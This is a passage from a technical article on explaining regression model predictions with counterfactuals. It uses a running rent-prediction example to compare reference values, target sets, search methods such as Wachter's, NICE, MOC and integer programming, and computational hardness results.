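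Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Abductive Explanations for Boosted Regression Trees*, found a similar dependence with an interval around the prediction. Their model sums the outputs of several decision trees, and their explanations consist of conditions such as "income above $2,000". In their example, the model predicts a loan of $2,000 for a married, self-employed applicant with a monthly income of $2,200. To guarantee a loan between $1,750 and $2,250, there are two minimal explanations:

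- an income above $2,000, self-employment and marriage
- an income above $2,000 but no more than $3,000, and self-employment

For the wider interval from $1,500 to $2,500, an income above $2,000 is enough.

### What the sets leave out

Neither kind of set contains any amounts. Anna learns from {balcony, condition} that changing both features could bring her to 1,000, but not that condition 4 would be enough, or even that the condition has to go up. Membership in a set also doesn't measure a feature's contribution. The missing balcony adds nothing to the 900 euros, but it belongs to a sufficient reason because holding the balcony as absent rules out another 60 euros.

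The sets also don't reflect the size of the gap. A reference value of 1,040 gives the same lists as 1,000, although Anna's gap widens from −100 to −140 euros. The lists change only when the reference value passes one of the highest rents in the table.

Audemard and colleagues restore some of this information with a measure they call imprecision, the width of the range of predictions that an explanation allows. With Anna's area and balcony fixed, the predicted rent can be anywhere from 820 to 980 euros, a width of 160. With her area and condition fixed, it must be between 900 and 960, a width of 60. Both reasons guarantee a predicted rent below 1,000, but the second explains much better why the prediction is close to 900.

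Bassan, Huang and Katz report a more common criticism, that guarantees without exceptions are too rigid and can make explanations very large. The usual remedy is to require only that the outcome hold with a certain probability. Suppose all ten combinations of balcony and condition are equally likely. With the area fixed at 70 m², the rent reaches 1,000 euros for only two of them, a balcony with condition 4 and a balcony with condition 5. The area alone therefore keeps the rent below 1,000 euros with a probability of 80%. This gives a shorter explanation, but someone has to choose the required probability and decide how likely each kind of flat is.

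### Axioms for counterfactual explanations

Contrastive sets name features, but most counterfactual explanations also give new values for them. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) compare both kinds by asking which properties a method can have. They consider classifiers in which each feature has finitely many values. The rent model is one of these if it predicts either "below 1,000" or "1,000 or more" and takes areas in whole square metres. Their nine axioms are as follows.

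| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | There is always at least one explanation. |
| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty. |
| Equivalence | Cases with the same outcome have the same explanations. |
| Feasibility | An explanation contains only values that the case has. |
| Coreness | It contains only values shared by all cases with that outcome. |
| Sceptical Validity | Any change to exactly the values in the explanation alters the outcome. |
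| Novelty | An explanation contains only values that the case does not have. |
| Strong Validity | Every case with the values in the explanation has a different outcome. |
| Weak Validity | Putting those values into the present case alters its outcome. |

Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can satisfy Success for all classifiers and cases together with any of these combinations:

- Non-Triviality and Coreness
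- Feasibility and Sceptical Validity
- Feasibility and Weak Validity
- Novelty and Strong Validity
- Non-Triviality, Feasibility and Novelty
- Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility
- Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Novelty

Success appears in all seven results because a method that never returns an explanation satisfies the other eight axioms. One obvious conflict is between Feasibility and Weak Validity, which together rule out every explanation because putting a flat's own values into it changes nothing. The conflict between Feasibility and Sceptical Validity is less obvious, and Anna's flat is an example. Her area could change to 100 m² or to 40 m², so changing it does not always bring the rent to 1,000. The same is true of every other set of her values.

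The axioms separate five types of explanation, two of which Amgoud and Cooper call necessary reasons. A global necessary reason is a set of values that every case with the outcome has. In their example, a classifier recommends the beach only on hot days, so "hot" is a global necessary reason for "beach". Flats below 1,000 euros share no such value. A sceptical necessary reason is a set of values of one case such that changing all of them, in any way, changes the outcome. Anna has none for a rent below 1,000 euros, but the missing balcony is one for a rent below 950, because the only way to change that value is to add a balcony, which brings the rent to 960.

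They call the other three types sufficient reasons, but "sufficient" here means sufficient for a different outcome, almost the reverse of the earlier sense. A global sufficient reason is a set of values that guarantees a different outcome for every case that has them. For example, an area of 85 m² and condition 3 guarantee a rent of at least 1,035 euros. A sceptical sufficient reason does the same using only values the case doesn't already have, such as an area of 90 m² for Anna. A credulous sufficient reason needs to change the outcome only for the case at hand. A balcony and condition 4 bring Anna's flat to 1,000 euros, but a 40 m² flat with both would still rent for 730.

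Nearly all existing methods, including the closest counterfactuals of Wachter and colleagues, produce credulous sufficient reasons. This is the only type of explanation that both always exists and applies to an individual case. Amgoud and Cooper are much more critical of the contrastive sets of Ignatiev and colleagues. Unless each feature has only two values, such a set may show that some change works but not which one, and they consider it "of no use to a human user". That seems too harsh in Anna's case, since she can guess that a better condition raises the rent, though she would still have to find out by how much.

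Amgoud and Cooper conclude that necessary reasons, when they exist, suit people best because they are short and do not have to list the alternatives. They base this on research showing that people like concise explanations, not on a user study comparing the five types. When the prediction is a number, necessary reasons will often not exist. A feature with many possible values usually has at least one other value that changes the prediction too little or in the wrong direction, and one such value prevents the feature from being a sceptical necessary reason by itself.

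## Choosing the reference value and the outputs that count as reaching it

Anna's reference value of 1,000 euros came from her own expectation, whereas many attribution methods measure from zero regardless of what the user expects. Zero is usually the decision boundary for a classifier's score, but it has no special meaning for a predicted rent and is far from realistic rents.

Letzgus and colleagues treat the reference value as part of the question, as when someone asks why an item is valued at 1,200 dollars rather than its usual 1,000. If a method chooses the reference value itself, its explanation may not address what the user wanted to know. They conclude that no single reference value can be recommended for all purposes, and they advise practitioners to ask the user.

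A default reference value far from the prediction also tends to produce an explanation dominated by coarse effects, such as the 630 euros attributed to area in Anna's case. In one study of a model that predicts age from photographs, the whole face of a 96-year-old accounted for the difference from age 10, but mainly the area around the eyes accounted for the difference from age 80. Letzgus, Müller and Montavon (2024), in *XpertAI*, found a similar pattern in a model of wine ratings. Price mattered most in distinguishing excellent wines from poor ones, but hardly at all in distinguishing them from good ones.

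Some users asked for a reference value have no second number in mind and only want to know how the model arrived at 900 euros, in which case the factual list is a better answer. Someone other than the user may also choose a value that serves their own interests. A letting agent who wanted Anna to accept 900 euros could compare her flat with one at 820, and every difference would favour her flat. The explanation should therefore state its reference value, whoever chose it.

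Some software already requires users of regression models to choose the outputs they want. *Counterfactual Explanations* (Dandl and Hofheinz, 2026), the manual for an R package, gives a default for classifiers, a probability between 0.5 and 1 for the desired class. It gives none for regression, so the user must enter a number or an interval. DiCE, a Python library, lets users of a two-class model request the "opposite" class. A predicted number, such as a rent of 900 euros, has no opposite, and the DiCE documentation describes a desired output range for regression models.

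### Where a reference value can come from

The table gives six possible sources for Anna's reference value. It assumes that the flats in the training data average 70 m² and condition 3, that half have a balcony, that her flat was in condition 2 last year, and that it costs her 950 euros a month. The neighbour's flat is the one from the earlier example, with 90 m², no balcony and condition 1.

| Source | Reference value | Gap | Question |
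|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | +900 | What makes up the whole rent? |
| Average prediction | 930 | −30 | Why is my flat cheaper than average? |
| Expectation | 1,000 | −100 | Why is the rent lower than I expected? |
| Past value | 860 | +40 | What has changed since last year? |
| Comparable case | 1,000 | −100 | Why is my neighbour's rent higher? |
| Decision threshold | 950 | −50 | Why doesn't the rent cover my costs? |

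Anna's expectation and her neighbour's flat give the same reference value, but only the neighbour's flat determines which features differ. A past value also determines this. Last year's flat differed only in condition, so the difference in condition must account for the whole 40 euros.

The average is easy to compute, but its value depends on which cases it includes. The gap of −30 euros comes entirely from the balcony, because Anna's flat has none and the average flat has half of one. If the average covered only flats with balconies, the gap would be −60 euros. Restricting the average can be useful when there is a reason for it. To explain the predicted energies of molecules, Letzgus and colleagues used the mean energy per atom among molecules with only single bonds, so that stronger bonds would stand out.

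Some reference values depend on the case being explained. In an example from *XpertAI*, an operator asks why a wind turbine is underperforming. The operator wants to compare its output with what the same turbine would produce in the same weather without the malfunction. Yesterday's output would be a poor reference if yesterday was windier.

### Types of target set

A counterfactual explanation needs a target set as well as a reference value. The next table applies five kinds of target set to some changes in Anna's flat. The bins in the last column run from 900 to just under 1,000, from 1,000 to just under 1,100, and so on.

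| Change | Prediction | Within 10 of 1,000 | 980 to 1,020 | At least 1,000 | At least 100 away from 900 | Different bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balcony | 960 | no | no | no | no | no |
| Condition 5 | 980 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Balcony, condition 4 | 1,000 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Balcony, condition 5 | 1,040 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 58 m² | 792 | no | no | no | yes | yes |
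| 69 m² | 891 | no | no | no | no | yes |

**An exact value** is the most literal reading of "why not 1,000?", but the model may never output it. If Anna's area stays at 70 m², the ten combinations of balcony and condition give ten different rents, and none of them is 990. A regression tree always has this problem, because it can return only the values stored at its leaves. André Artelt and Barbara Hammer's survey, *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019), therefore suggests an interval of acceptable predictions.

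A small tolerance around the exact value has the same effect, and the model's error is one guide to how large the tolerance should be. Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, stop changing a photograph once the prediction is within 0.05 of the reference value, which is close to the error of their models on held-out photographs of faces. If the rent model were typically wrong by 40 euros, it would make little sense to reject a flat with a predicted rent of 995 euros because Anna's reference value is 1,000.

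Another way to avoid an impossible demand is to penalize a miss instead of forbidding it. Kinjo (2026), in *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, gives this as one reason why many methods minimize a weighted sum of the miss and the size of the change. The weight then acts as a tolerance, though not a very visible one. Suppose that only Anna's area can change and that the method minimizes

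λ × (shortfall from 1,000 in euros)² + (added area in m²)

The minimum is where the shortfall equals 1/(18λ). With λ = 0.01 the prediction is about 6 euros short of 1,000, and with λ = 0.001 it is about 56 euros short. Few users could guess the shortfall from λ.

An interval makes the tolerance explicit. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023), who describe the R package *counterfactuals*, define a validity score that is zero inside the interval and otherwise equals the distance to its nearer end. For the interval from 980 to 1,020, Anna's flat scores 80 as it is now and 40 in condition 4. Intervals also make it easy to adapt classifier methods to regression. For example, WhatIf returns the most similar case in the data that has a different class, and Dandl and colleagues adapt it to return the most similar case with a prediction in the interval.

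Another method in the package does not require candidates to reach the interval. It weighs the validity score against other aims, such as a small change, and returns every candidate that no other candidate beats overall. It could offer Anna the flat in condition 4, which misses the interval by 40 euros but needs less renovation than condition 5. Users can set how far a candidate may miss the interval before the method penalizes it.

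**"At least 1,000"** suits Anna better if she is thinking about income, since she would hardly object to 1,040. It is the wrong target set for a predicted blood sugar level, where overshooting can be as bad as falling short. When the output varies continuously, the smallest change that reaches "at least 1,000" usually stops at exactly 1,000. The difference matters when outputs come in steps. For example, with the area fixed at 70 m² and a reference value of 1,010, the next rent up is 1,040, which is at least 1,010 but not within 10 euros of it.

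**"At least ε away"** requires no reference value, only a minimum change ε. With ε = 100, a flat at 792 euros qualifies as well as one at 1,000. This is a reasonable way to find out what the model is sensitive to, but it doesn't answer Anna's question, because she didn't ask why her rent wasn't 792.

**Bins** turn the number into a class, and they bring back the trivial counterfactuals that a target set should prevent. Anna's 900 euros is at the bottom of its bin, so losing one square metre moves it to a lower bin, while adding a balcony worth 60 euros leaves it in the same bin. Bins are easier to justify when their edges mean something, as the edges of tax brackets do. Otherwise, stating the desired interval is simpler.

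### Why thresholds are brittle

Spooner and colleagues object to "at least ε away" on two grounds. It treats all qualifying outputs alike, however far they overshoot, and a slightly different ε can lead to a very different answer. They illustrate the second point with a model whose output always rises with its one input. Starting from an input q, there are two candidates, x₁ and a larger x₂, and two thresholds, ε₁ and a larger ε₂, such that

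f(q) < f(q) + ε₁ < f(x₁) < f(q) + ε₂ < f(x₂)

The threshold ε₁ selects x₁. The threshold ε₂ narrowly excludes x₁ and selects x₂, which may be much further from q. The user cannot know beforehand which threshold is better.

In the rent formula, each extra euro requires only a ninth of a square metre, so a slightly higher threshold leads to a slightly larger flat. But suppose the predicted rent stayed level between 80 and 95 m² and then rose again at the same rate. An 80 m² flat, otherwise like Anna's, would have a predicted rent of 990 euros. With ε = 90, the smallest area that raises the rent by at least ε is 80 m². With ε = 91, it is 95.1 m², so raising the threshold by one euro adds about 15 m².

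However, the jump is a fact about the model, and sometimes the user needs to know it. If Anna's costs were 991 euros, a flat of 80 m² would not cover them, and telling her that it nearly did would not help her. The objection is strongest when someone has picked ε arbitrarily, and it then applies equally to the edge of an interval or a tolerance.

### Scoring outputs with a potential

The alternative that Spooner and colleagues propose is a potential, a smooth function that gives every output a score. The search then looks for an input whose output has the highest score, which they do with Bayesian optimisation, a method that needs relatively few evaluations of the model. For a candidate output y, their potential is

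z = (y − f(x)) / w

score = z² × exp(−z²)

where w is a width that the user sets. The score is zero at the present prediction, which excludes trivial changes. It is highest, at about 0.37, where y differs from f(x) by exactly w, and then falls back towards zero. A one-sided version scores only higher outputs or only lower ones. For Anna, with w = 100 and only higher outputs counting, 950 euros scores about 0.19, 1,000 scores 0.37 and 1,200 scores 0.001.

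In the model with the level stretch, the 80 m² flat at 990 euros scores 0.360, only slightly less than the 0.368 of a flat at 1,000. A strict threshold of 1,000 would exclude the 80 m² flat. But the potential depends only on outputs, so a search for the highest score would still choose a flat of 96.1 m² instead. To prevent this, the user has to add a penalty for large changes, which the method permits. Even a small penalty would be enough, because the scores differ so little.

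Setting w largely brings back the arbitrary choice of a reference value, because the peak is at f(x) + w. For a prediction of 900, setting w to 100 is the same as choosing 1,000 as the reference value. Spooner and colleagues use w this way in an experiment with a model that predicts each person's probability of having a high income. They took young adults with a predicted probability of at least 90% and set w so that the peak was at 50%.

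They also reintroduce a threshold by defining the target set as the outputs whose score is at least a certain share of the best score the model can reach. With a share of 90%, Anna's target set runs from about 978 to 1,024 euros, and its ends are as sharp as those of any other interval. If she wanted 1,200 instead, w would be 300 and the target set would run from about 1,134 to 1,271, three times as wide only because the reference value is three times as far away. She could correct this by requiring a higher share, but she would then have one more number to choose.

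The potential therefore penalises near misses lightly, but it does not remove the need to choose. It also suits some questions better than others. With w = 100, a flat at 910 euros scores 0.01, ten times as much as one at 1,200. A landlord would rank them the other way round, so "at least 1,000" remains the better target set for her.

### Reference values outside the model's range

The rent model's predictions range from 550 euros (40 m², no balcony, condition 1) to 1,310 (100 m², a balcony, condition 5). If Anna had expected 1,400, no flat would satisfy "at least 1,400", and a method that accepts only outputs in the target set would return nothing. In a more complicated model, it can be hard even to establish that no input reaches the target set.

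A method that maximizes a potential returns the best input it can find instead. Using a model of taxi journeys in New York, Spooner and colleagues started from a 410-metre trip with one passenger and asked what would increase its predicted duration by various percentages. The search could add up to two passengers, move the trip by up to two days and two hours, and change the distance within limits. It matched the 50% target almost exactly. When the target was 100%, the largest increase it found was 57.9%. An exhaustive check confirmed that some of their targets were out of reach.

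Such a best effort is useful as long as the user also learns that it missed the reference value. For Anna's 1,400 euros, it would be the flat at 1,310, and the explanation would have to mention the remaining 90 euros. She should also learn that no flat in the model reaches 1,400, because this means that either her expectation is too high or the model does not cover the kind of flat she has in mind.

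Zero is also outside the range. An attribution that starts from a reference input needs an input whose prediction equals the reference value, and no flat in this model has a predicted rent of zero. Even an impossible flat with no area, no balcony and a condition grade of 0 would have a predicted rent of 150 euros. This is why the factual list for Anna's 900 euros includes a base amount that belongs to none of her flat's features.

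### The missing boundary

Palar and colleagues find counterfactuals less intuitive in regression because there is no class boundary to cross. A refused applicant can learn what would have led to a different outcome, approval, while Anna can learn only what would have led to a different amount, such as 1,000 euros.

But they allow exceptions. They write that counterfactuals may be very useful in reliability analysis and for systems with bifurcations, where a small change in a parameter switches the system to a different kind of behaviour. For example, an engineer who predicts the stress on a beam knows the stress at which the beam fails. The model's output is still a number, but the failure point divides the possible values into two outcomes that matter. A reference value with its own meaning can therefore supply the boundary that regression lacks, although *XpertAI* emphasizes that someone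 has to define it anew for each question.

How well this works depends on where the reference value came from. Anna's costs of 950 euros are a real boundary, since she loses money below it. Her expectation of 1,000 is a weaker boundary. A prediction of 995 would probably not have puzzled her, and she probably could not say at what number she would have started to ask why.

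## Searching for an input that reaches the reference value

Once someone has chosen a reference value and a target set, the remaining task is to find a changed input. Many methods follow Wachter and colleagues, who look for the input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − ỹ)² + d(x, x′)

This is the general form of the weighted sum from the previous section, with λ as the weight on a miss and d as the distance between the two inputs. Wachter and colleagues tried it on neural networks. They kept the trained network fixed and adjusted the input in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the total. This search can get stuck at a candidate that is better only than its close neighbours, so they started from several random inputs and kept the best result.

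### Why a fixed weight falls short

For a linear model, one can calculate exactly where the minimum lies. Let w be the list of feature weights, δ = x′ − x the change in the input, and d the squared distance, the sum of the squared changes. The change in the prediction is w·δ, each feature's weight times its change, added up. The candidate therefore misses the reference value by gap + w·δ, and the quantity to minimise is

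λ(gap + w·δ)² + ‖δ‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

δ = −λ(gap + w·δ) w

so each feature moves in proportion to its weight. Taking the product of both sides with w and solving for w·δ gives

w·δ = −gap × λ‖w‖² / (1 + λ‖w‖²)

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The fraction is the share of the gap that the change closes, and it is below 1 for every finite λ. If λ‖w‖² is 9, the share is 9/10, so Anna's prediction rises by 90 euros and stops at 990. Getting within one euro of 1,000 would take a value of 99.

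With an absolute-value distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes without squaring them, the shortfall does not depend on the gap. In the earlier example where only the area could change and λ was 0.001, the search stopped about 56 euros short. It would stop short by the same amount if the reference value were 1,100. If the gap had been smaller than that shortfall, for example 50 euros, the search would have returned Anna's present flat unchanged.

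A hard constraint avoids the shortfall by limiting the search to inputs whose predictions reach the reference value, or fall in the target set. The search then picks the closest of these inputs. Wachter and colleagues aim for this too. Their full formula also maximises over λ, which gives any remaining miss an infinite penalty. In practice, they raise λ and search again until the prediction is close enough.

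Other methods keep λ fixed, because there may be no input that satisfies the constraint and because, according to Kinjo, the constrained problem is often hard to solve. A fixed λ does little harm as long as the explanation reports the new input's actual prediction. If the changed flat has a predicted rent of 990 euros, for example, the explanation should report 990 euros rather than 1,000.

### What counts as close

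Searching with the unscaled squared distance also produces strange advice for Anna. To reach 990 euros, she would have to add 0.15 m², 1.02 balconies and 0.68 of a condition grade. The distance counts a square metre, a balcony and a grade as equally large changes, so the search mostly changes the features that add the most euros per unit. The formula also doesn't require a whole number of balconies.

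Wachter and colleagues encountered both problems with a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, entrance exam (LSAT) score and race. They asked what would have to change for the network to predict 0, the average on its standardised scale. The first results included students whose race was 0.3 or −0.4, although the data coded race only as 0 for white and 1 for black. They fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the closer result.

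The next table shows what this corrected search gave for one white student, whose prediction was −0.57.

| Distance | Grade-point average | LSAT score |
|---|---|---|
| Actual values | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared, unscaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute, scaled by median absolute deviation | 2.7 | 34.9 |

Grade-point averages vary much less than exam scores, so without scaling, a rise of 5.7 grade points counts as a modest change, even though American averages normally stop at about 4. Scaling corrects this. Using the absolute distance also leaves the average unchanged, so the explanation needs to mention only the exam.

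That last distance is the one Wachter and colleagues recommend as a first choice:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / MADᵢ

MADᵢ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of feature i's values from their median. Outliers affect it less than they affect the standard deviation. But it works badly for yes-or-no features, such as whether a flat has a balcony. Unless exactly half the flats have one, more than half share the same value, so MADᵢ is zero and the formula divides by zero. The feature then needs another scale.

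Minimizing an absolute distance tends to change few features because each further unit of change adds the same amount to the distance. In a linear model, the distance is smallest when the whole change goes into the feature that moves the prediction furthest toward the reference value per unit of distance. With a squared distance, the first small change to any feature adds almost nothing and later ones add more and more, so changing every feature a little gives a smaller total.

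Suppose the median absolute deviation is 10 m² for area, one grade for condition and 0.5 for the balcony. Moving one unit of distance then changes the prediction by 90 euros for area, 40 for condition and 30 for the balcony. The table lists some ways Anna's flat could reach exactly 1,000 euros.

| Change | Absolute distance, scaled | Squared distance, unscaled | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
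| 11.1 m² more | 1.11 | 123.5 | 1 |
| 6.7 m² more, condition 4 | 1.67 | 45.4 | 2 |
| 2.2 m² more, condition 5 | 2.22 | 8.9 | 2 |
| 4.4 m² more, balcony | 2.44 | 20.8 | 2 |
| Balcony, condition 4 | 3.00 | 2.0 | 2 |

The scaled absolute distance ranks the larger flat first and the renovation last, and the unscaled squared distance does the opposite. Neither distance reflects that Anna cannot enlarge her flat. If she tells the method to keep the area fixed, only the balcony with condition 4 remains, so the choice of distance no longer matters.

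Holding a feature fixed can also hide the prediction's dependence on it. Two of the five examples that Wachter and colleagues print are black students, and for both, the closest input changed the student's race to white as well as the exam score. Holding race fixed would have given these students advice they could use, but it would not have revealed that the prediction depended on their race.

### Starting from real cases

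WhatIf, which Dandl and colleagues adapted to regression, avoids fractional balconies by looking only at real cases. Suppose Anna wants at least 1,000 euros, and the most similar flat in the data that qualifies has 74 m², a balcony and condition 4, with a prediction of 1,036. WhatIf returns this flat. Its combination of features is certainly possible, but the flat differs from Anna's in three features when two would be enough.

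NICE (nearest instance counterfactual explanations) starts from such a neighbour and copies its values one at a time:

1. Find the most similar case that has a prediction in the target set and whose prediction was also accurate. For regression, Dandl and colleagues let the user set the largest acceptable error.
2. For each feature in which the neighbour differs, make a candidate by copying that one value into the actual input.
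3. Keep the candidate with the highest reward, which is its progress towards the target set divided by a cost. The cost can reflect the number of changed features, the distance or the loss of plausibility.
4. Stop if this candidate is in the target set. Otherwise repeat from step 2, starting from this candidate.

If the aim is to minimise the number of changed features, NICE first tries each change separately. The model predicts 936 euros with the larger area, 960 with the balcony and 940 with condition 4, so NICE keeps the balcony. It then tries adding each of the other two changes. The prediction is 996 euros with the balcony and the larger area, and 1,000 with the balcony and condition 4, and NICE stops at the flat with a balcony and condition 4.

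The procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best single step each time and never goes back, so it can miss a closer solution. Suppose NICE uses the Gower distance instead of counting changed features. This distance divides each numerical difference by the feature's range in the data and averages over the features. Four square metres are a tiny part of the range, so NICE now copies the area first and then the condition, but the prediction is still 976 euros. It has to copy the balcony as well, which makes the result identical to the neighbour. That flat is slightly further from Anna's (0.44) than the one NICE found by counting features (0.42).

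### Exact search

Integer programming finds the best solution to a problem with whole-number variables, or proves that there is none. For the rent model, let a be the added square metres, b the added balcony (0 or 1) and c the change in condition. With the scales above, the problem is to minimise

|a|/10 + 2b + |c|, subject to 9a + 60b + 40c = 100

If areas must be whole square metres, only two flats satisfy the constraint. One is Anna's flat with a balcony and condition 4, at a distance of 3. The other is her neighbour's, with 90 m², no balcony and condition 1, at a distance of 4. If the constraint is "at least 100" instead, the closest flat has 82 m² and a prediction of 1,008, at a distance of 1.2, so the answer changes from a renovation to a larger flat.

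The same technique works for ensembles of decision trees, which have no useful gradient because their predictions stay level and then jump. A yes-or-no variable for each leaf indicates whether the candidate falls in that leaf. Constraints ensure that the leaves chosen in different trees are compatible, since a flat cannot be above 80 m² in one tree and below it in another. The prediction is a sum of leaf values, so requiring it to be at least 1,000 adds just one more linear constraint.

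Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, report that their version finds the best explanation within seconds, even for large ensembles. It can also rule out implausible candidates with an isolation forest, a set of random trees that identifies unusual cases by how few splits it takes to separate them from the rest. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) adds a constraint programming formulation, another exact technique, and compares it on ten datasets with integer programming and with solvers for logical formulas.

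In the worst case, the time for an exact search grows exponentially with the number of leaves. *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2023) presents a faster method that lacks the guarantee of an exact search. A forest divides the possible inputs into regions where the prediction is constant, and the method searches only the regions that contain real cases. It works for regression forests as well as classifiers. It is a compromise between WhatIf and an exact search, because the result need not be a real case but must be in the same region as one.

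### Evolving a set of candidates

MOC (multi-objective counterfactual explanations) is the method in Dandl and colleagues' package that may also return candidates outside the target interval. It doesn't need λ because it keeps four aims separate: closeness to the target interval, closeness to the actual input, few changed features, and closeness to real data. The search imitates evolution. It starts with a population of candidates, which can be random, and in each generation combines pairs of them and randomly alters some of their values. It also resets some features to their original values to avoid unnecessary changes. It then keeps the candidates that do well on the four aims. The search ends after a set number of generations or when the population stops improving.

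Users can weigh the four aims once they see the candidates, but many candidates may miss the target. In one example with a credit model, the target was a probability of at least 60% of being a good risk, and only 22 of the 53 candidates MOC returned reached it.

Other recent work on evolutionary search still focuses on classifiers. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025), for example, defines a counterfactual by its different class label.

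### Bayesian optimisation

Spooner and colleagues designed their method for models that are slow to run or whose outputs are all the user can see. It first runs the model on a few inputs and fits a Gaussian process to the results. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives an expected output and an uncertainty for every untried input. The method uses these to find the input with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far, where the score is their potential, which peaks at the reference value. It runs the model on that input, updates the Gaussian process and repeats.

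It may seem simpler to fit the Gaussian process directly to the scores, since those are what the search maximises. Spooner and colleagues show why this wastes information, with an example that carries over to Anna. Suppose the search has tried her flat, at 900 euros, and one of 92.2 m², at 1,100. With the width set to 100, their scores are 0 and about 0.07. Nothing in those two numbers suggests that the highest possible score, 0.37, lies between them. But the two rents do suggest it, because a model that changes continuously from 900 to 1,100 must pass through 1,000. The method therefore models f and applies the known score formula afterwards. (A tree ensemble may jump over 1,000, so for such a model the two rents are only a hint.)

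Modelling f also means the same results can be used for several questions. If Anna next asks about 1,100 euros, the flats already tried are just as informative as before, whereas a model of the scores would have to be rebuilt.

Spooner and colleagues prove that, under certain regularity conditions, the method converges to the best possible score as the number of runs grows without limit. The proof also covers models without gradients. It does not establish how close the search will be after, say, 50 runs.

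### Tests on predicted numbers

There is much less evidence for predicted numbers than for classes. Dandl and colleagues compared WhatIf, NICE and MOC on six datasets with five types of model, but all the models were two-class classifiers. WhatIf was the fastest and changed the most features. MOC generally stayed closest to the original input, and NICE found candidates closer to real data. With 100 features, NICE took about twice as long as MOC on average. It needed many steps because Dandl and colleagues let it continue until it had recreated the whole neighbour, which can mean evaluating 5,050 candidates for each type of reward.

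Their one regression example applies NICE to a regression tree that predicts the concentration of retinol in blood plasma from 13 features, trained on data from 315 people. The tree predicted 343 ng/ml for one person, and the target was at least 500 ng/ml. Raising the beta-carotene level was enough to reach the target, while changing the age alone had no effect. The example shows that the method runs on regression models, but not how well it works across many cases.

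Spooner and colleagues tested regression only on the 410-metre taxi trip from the previous section. They also varied how many features the search could change when it aimed for a 20% longer trip.

| Features allowed to change | Changes found | Predicted increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.16 km further | 19.6% |
| 2 | 1.12 km further, two days later | 19.5% |
| 3 | 1.18 km further, one day later, one hour earlier | 19.9% |
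| 4 | 0.92 km further, two days earlier, one hour later, two more passengers | 20.9% |

All four are close to the target, so restricting the search to one feature barely reduced accuracy here. For an increase of 10%, the search made the trip 310 metres shorter, so the model predicts that a 100-metre ride takes longer than a 410-metre one. Spooner and colleagues suggest traffic or location as possible reasons. Their method does not require candidates to resemble real data, so the search may also have reached inputs for which the model had few real trips to learn from.

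The larger test used a classifier that predicted the probability of a high income. The method reached higher scores than random search, a gradient method and Bayesian optimisation of the scores themselves, although random search came close. It changed weekly working hours by 4.2 on average, compared with 10 to 12 for the other methods. It also raised people's age by 16.8 years on average, which is not useful as advice.

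Kinjo measured how far the prediction remains from the reference value when λ is fixed. The data came from a made-up formula with either two or ten features, the models were ensembles of trees, and the reference value was the 90th percentile of the outcomes. Minimising the objective directly, from 20 starting points, missed the reference value by about 0.11 with two features and 0.13 with ten. These misses hardly mattered because the models' typical errors were larger, at about 0.38 and 0.65.

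Kinjo also tested a model of monthly Google searches for the manga *One Piece*, on a scale from 0 to 100. For this test he treated the objective as a probability distribution over candidate inputs and drew samples from it. With two features and 110 starting months, picking the most probable sample gave a mean squared miss of 1.04, or about one point on the scale. Averaging the samples instead gave a mean squared miss of 29.4, because the average of two good inputs can lie in a region where the prediction is far from the reference value. The method could also propose search volumes below 0 or above 100, so a small miss doesn't guarantee that the input is possible.

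These tests use different data and different measures, so they cannot settle which method is best for regression.

### How hard the search is

Spooner and colleagues proved in 2021 that deciding whether any input reaches the target set is NP-complete. Running the model is an easy way to check a proposed input, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Such a method would also quickly solve every other problem whose answers are easy to check. To see why, suppose a model returns 1,000 if a complicated logical formula is true of its yes-or-no inputs, and 900 otherwise. Deciding whether any input reaches 1,000 then means deciding whether the formula can be true, which is the standard NP-complete problem.

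For models with gradients, they also studied the more modest goal of finding an input where small steps no longer improve the score. Such an input always exists, but finding it is as hard as any problem in the class CLS, which includes finding the points where gradient descent stops. Researchers know no fast method for all problems in this class either. Finding the input with the best score is at least as hard.

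Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, prove that even approximating the optimum is intractable in general. They take the objective of Wachter and colleagues with yes-or-no features and consider three kinds of regression model: neural networks with a single hidden layer, averages of decision trees, and nearest-neighbour models. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within any fixed factor of the optimum, or even within a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the model. The proofs translate logical puzzles into models so that a good enough approximation would solve the puzzle.

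The search is easy for some models. The survey part of the same paper lists efficient exact methods for single decision trees, linear classifiers, and classifiers whose output can only rise as each feature rises. The search can become hard when the target is an exact number. With a linear classifier and yes-or-no features, one can change the most helpful features first until the class changes. But to reach exactly 1,000 euros with a linear regression model, one must select weights that add up to exactly 100. This is the subset sum problem, which is also NP-complete. It is manageable when the weights are small whole numbers, as in the rent model, and a target of "at least 1,000" avoids it.

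All these results concern the worst case. They rule out a method that is fast and reliable for every possible model, but Parmentier and Vidal still solved realistic tree ensembles in seconds. The 2026 theorems also don't settle the case of continuous features. Artelt and colleagues conclude that it may often be better to look for a reasonable counterfactual than for the best one, and that applications that need the best one may have to use simpler models. For a user like Anna, "the smallest change" therefore usually means the smallest change the method found. Only an exact search can establish that no smaller change would work, or that no flat reaches her target.

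### A target for a whole group

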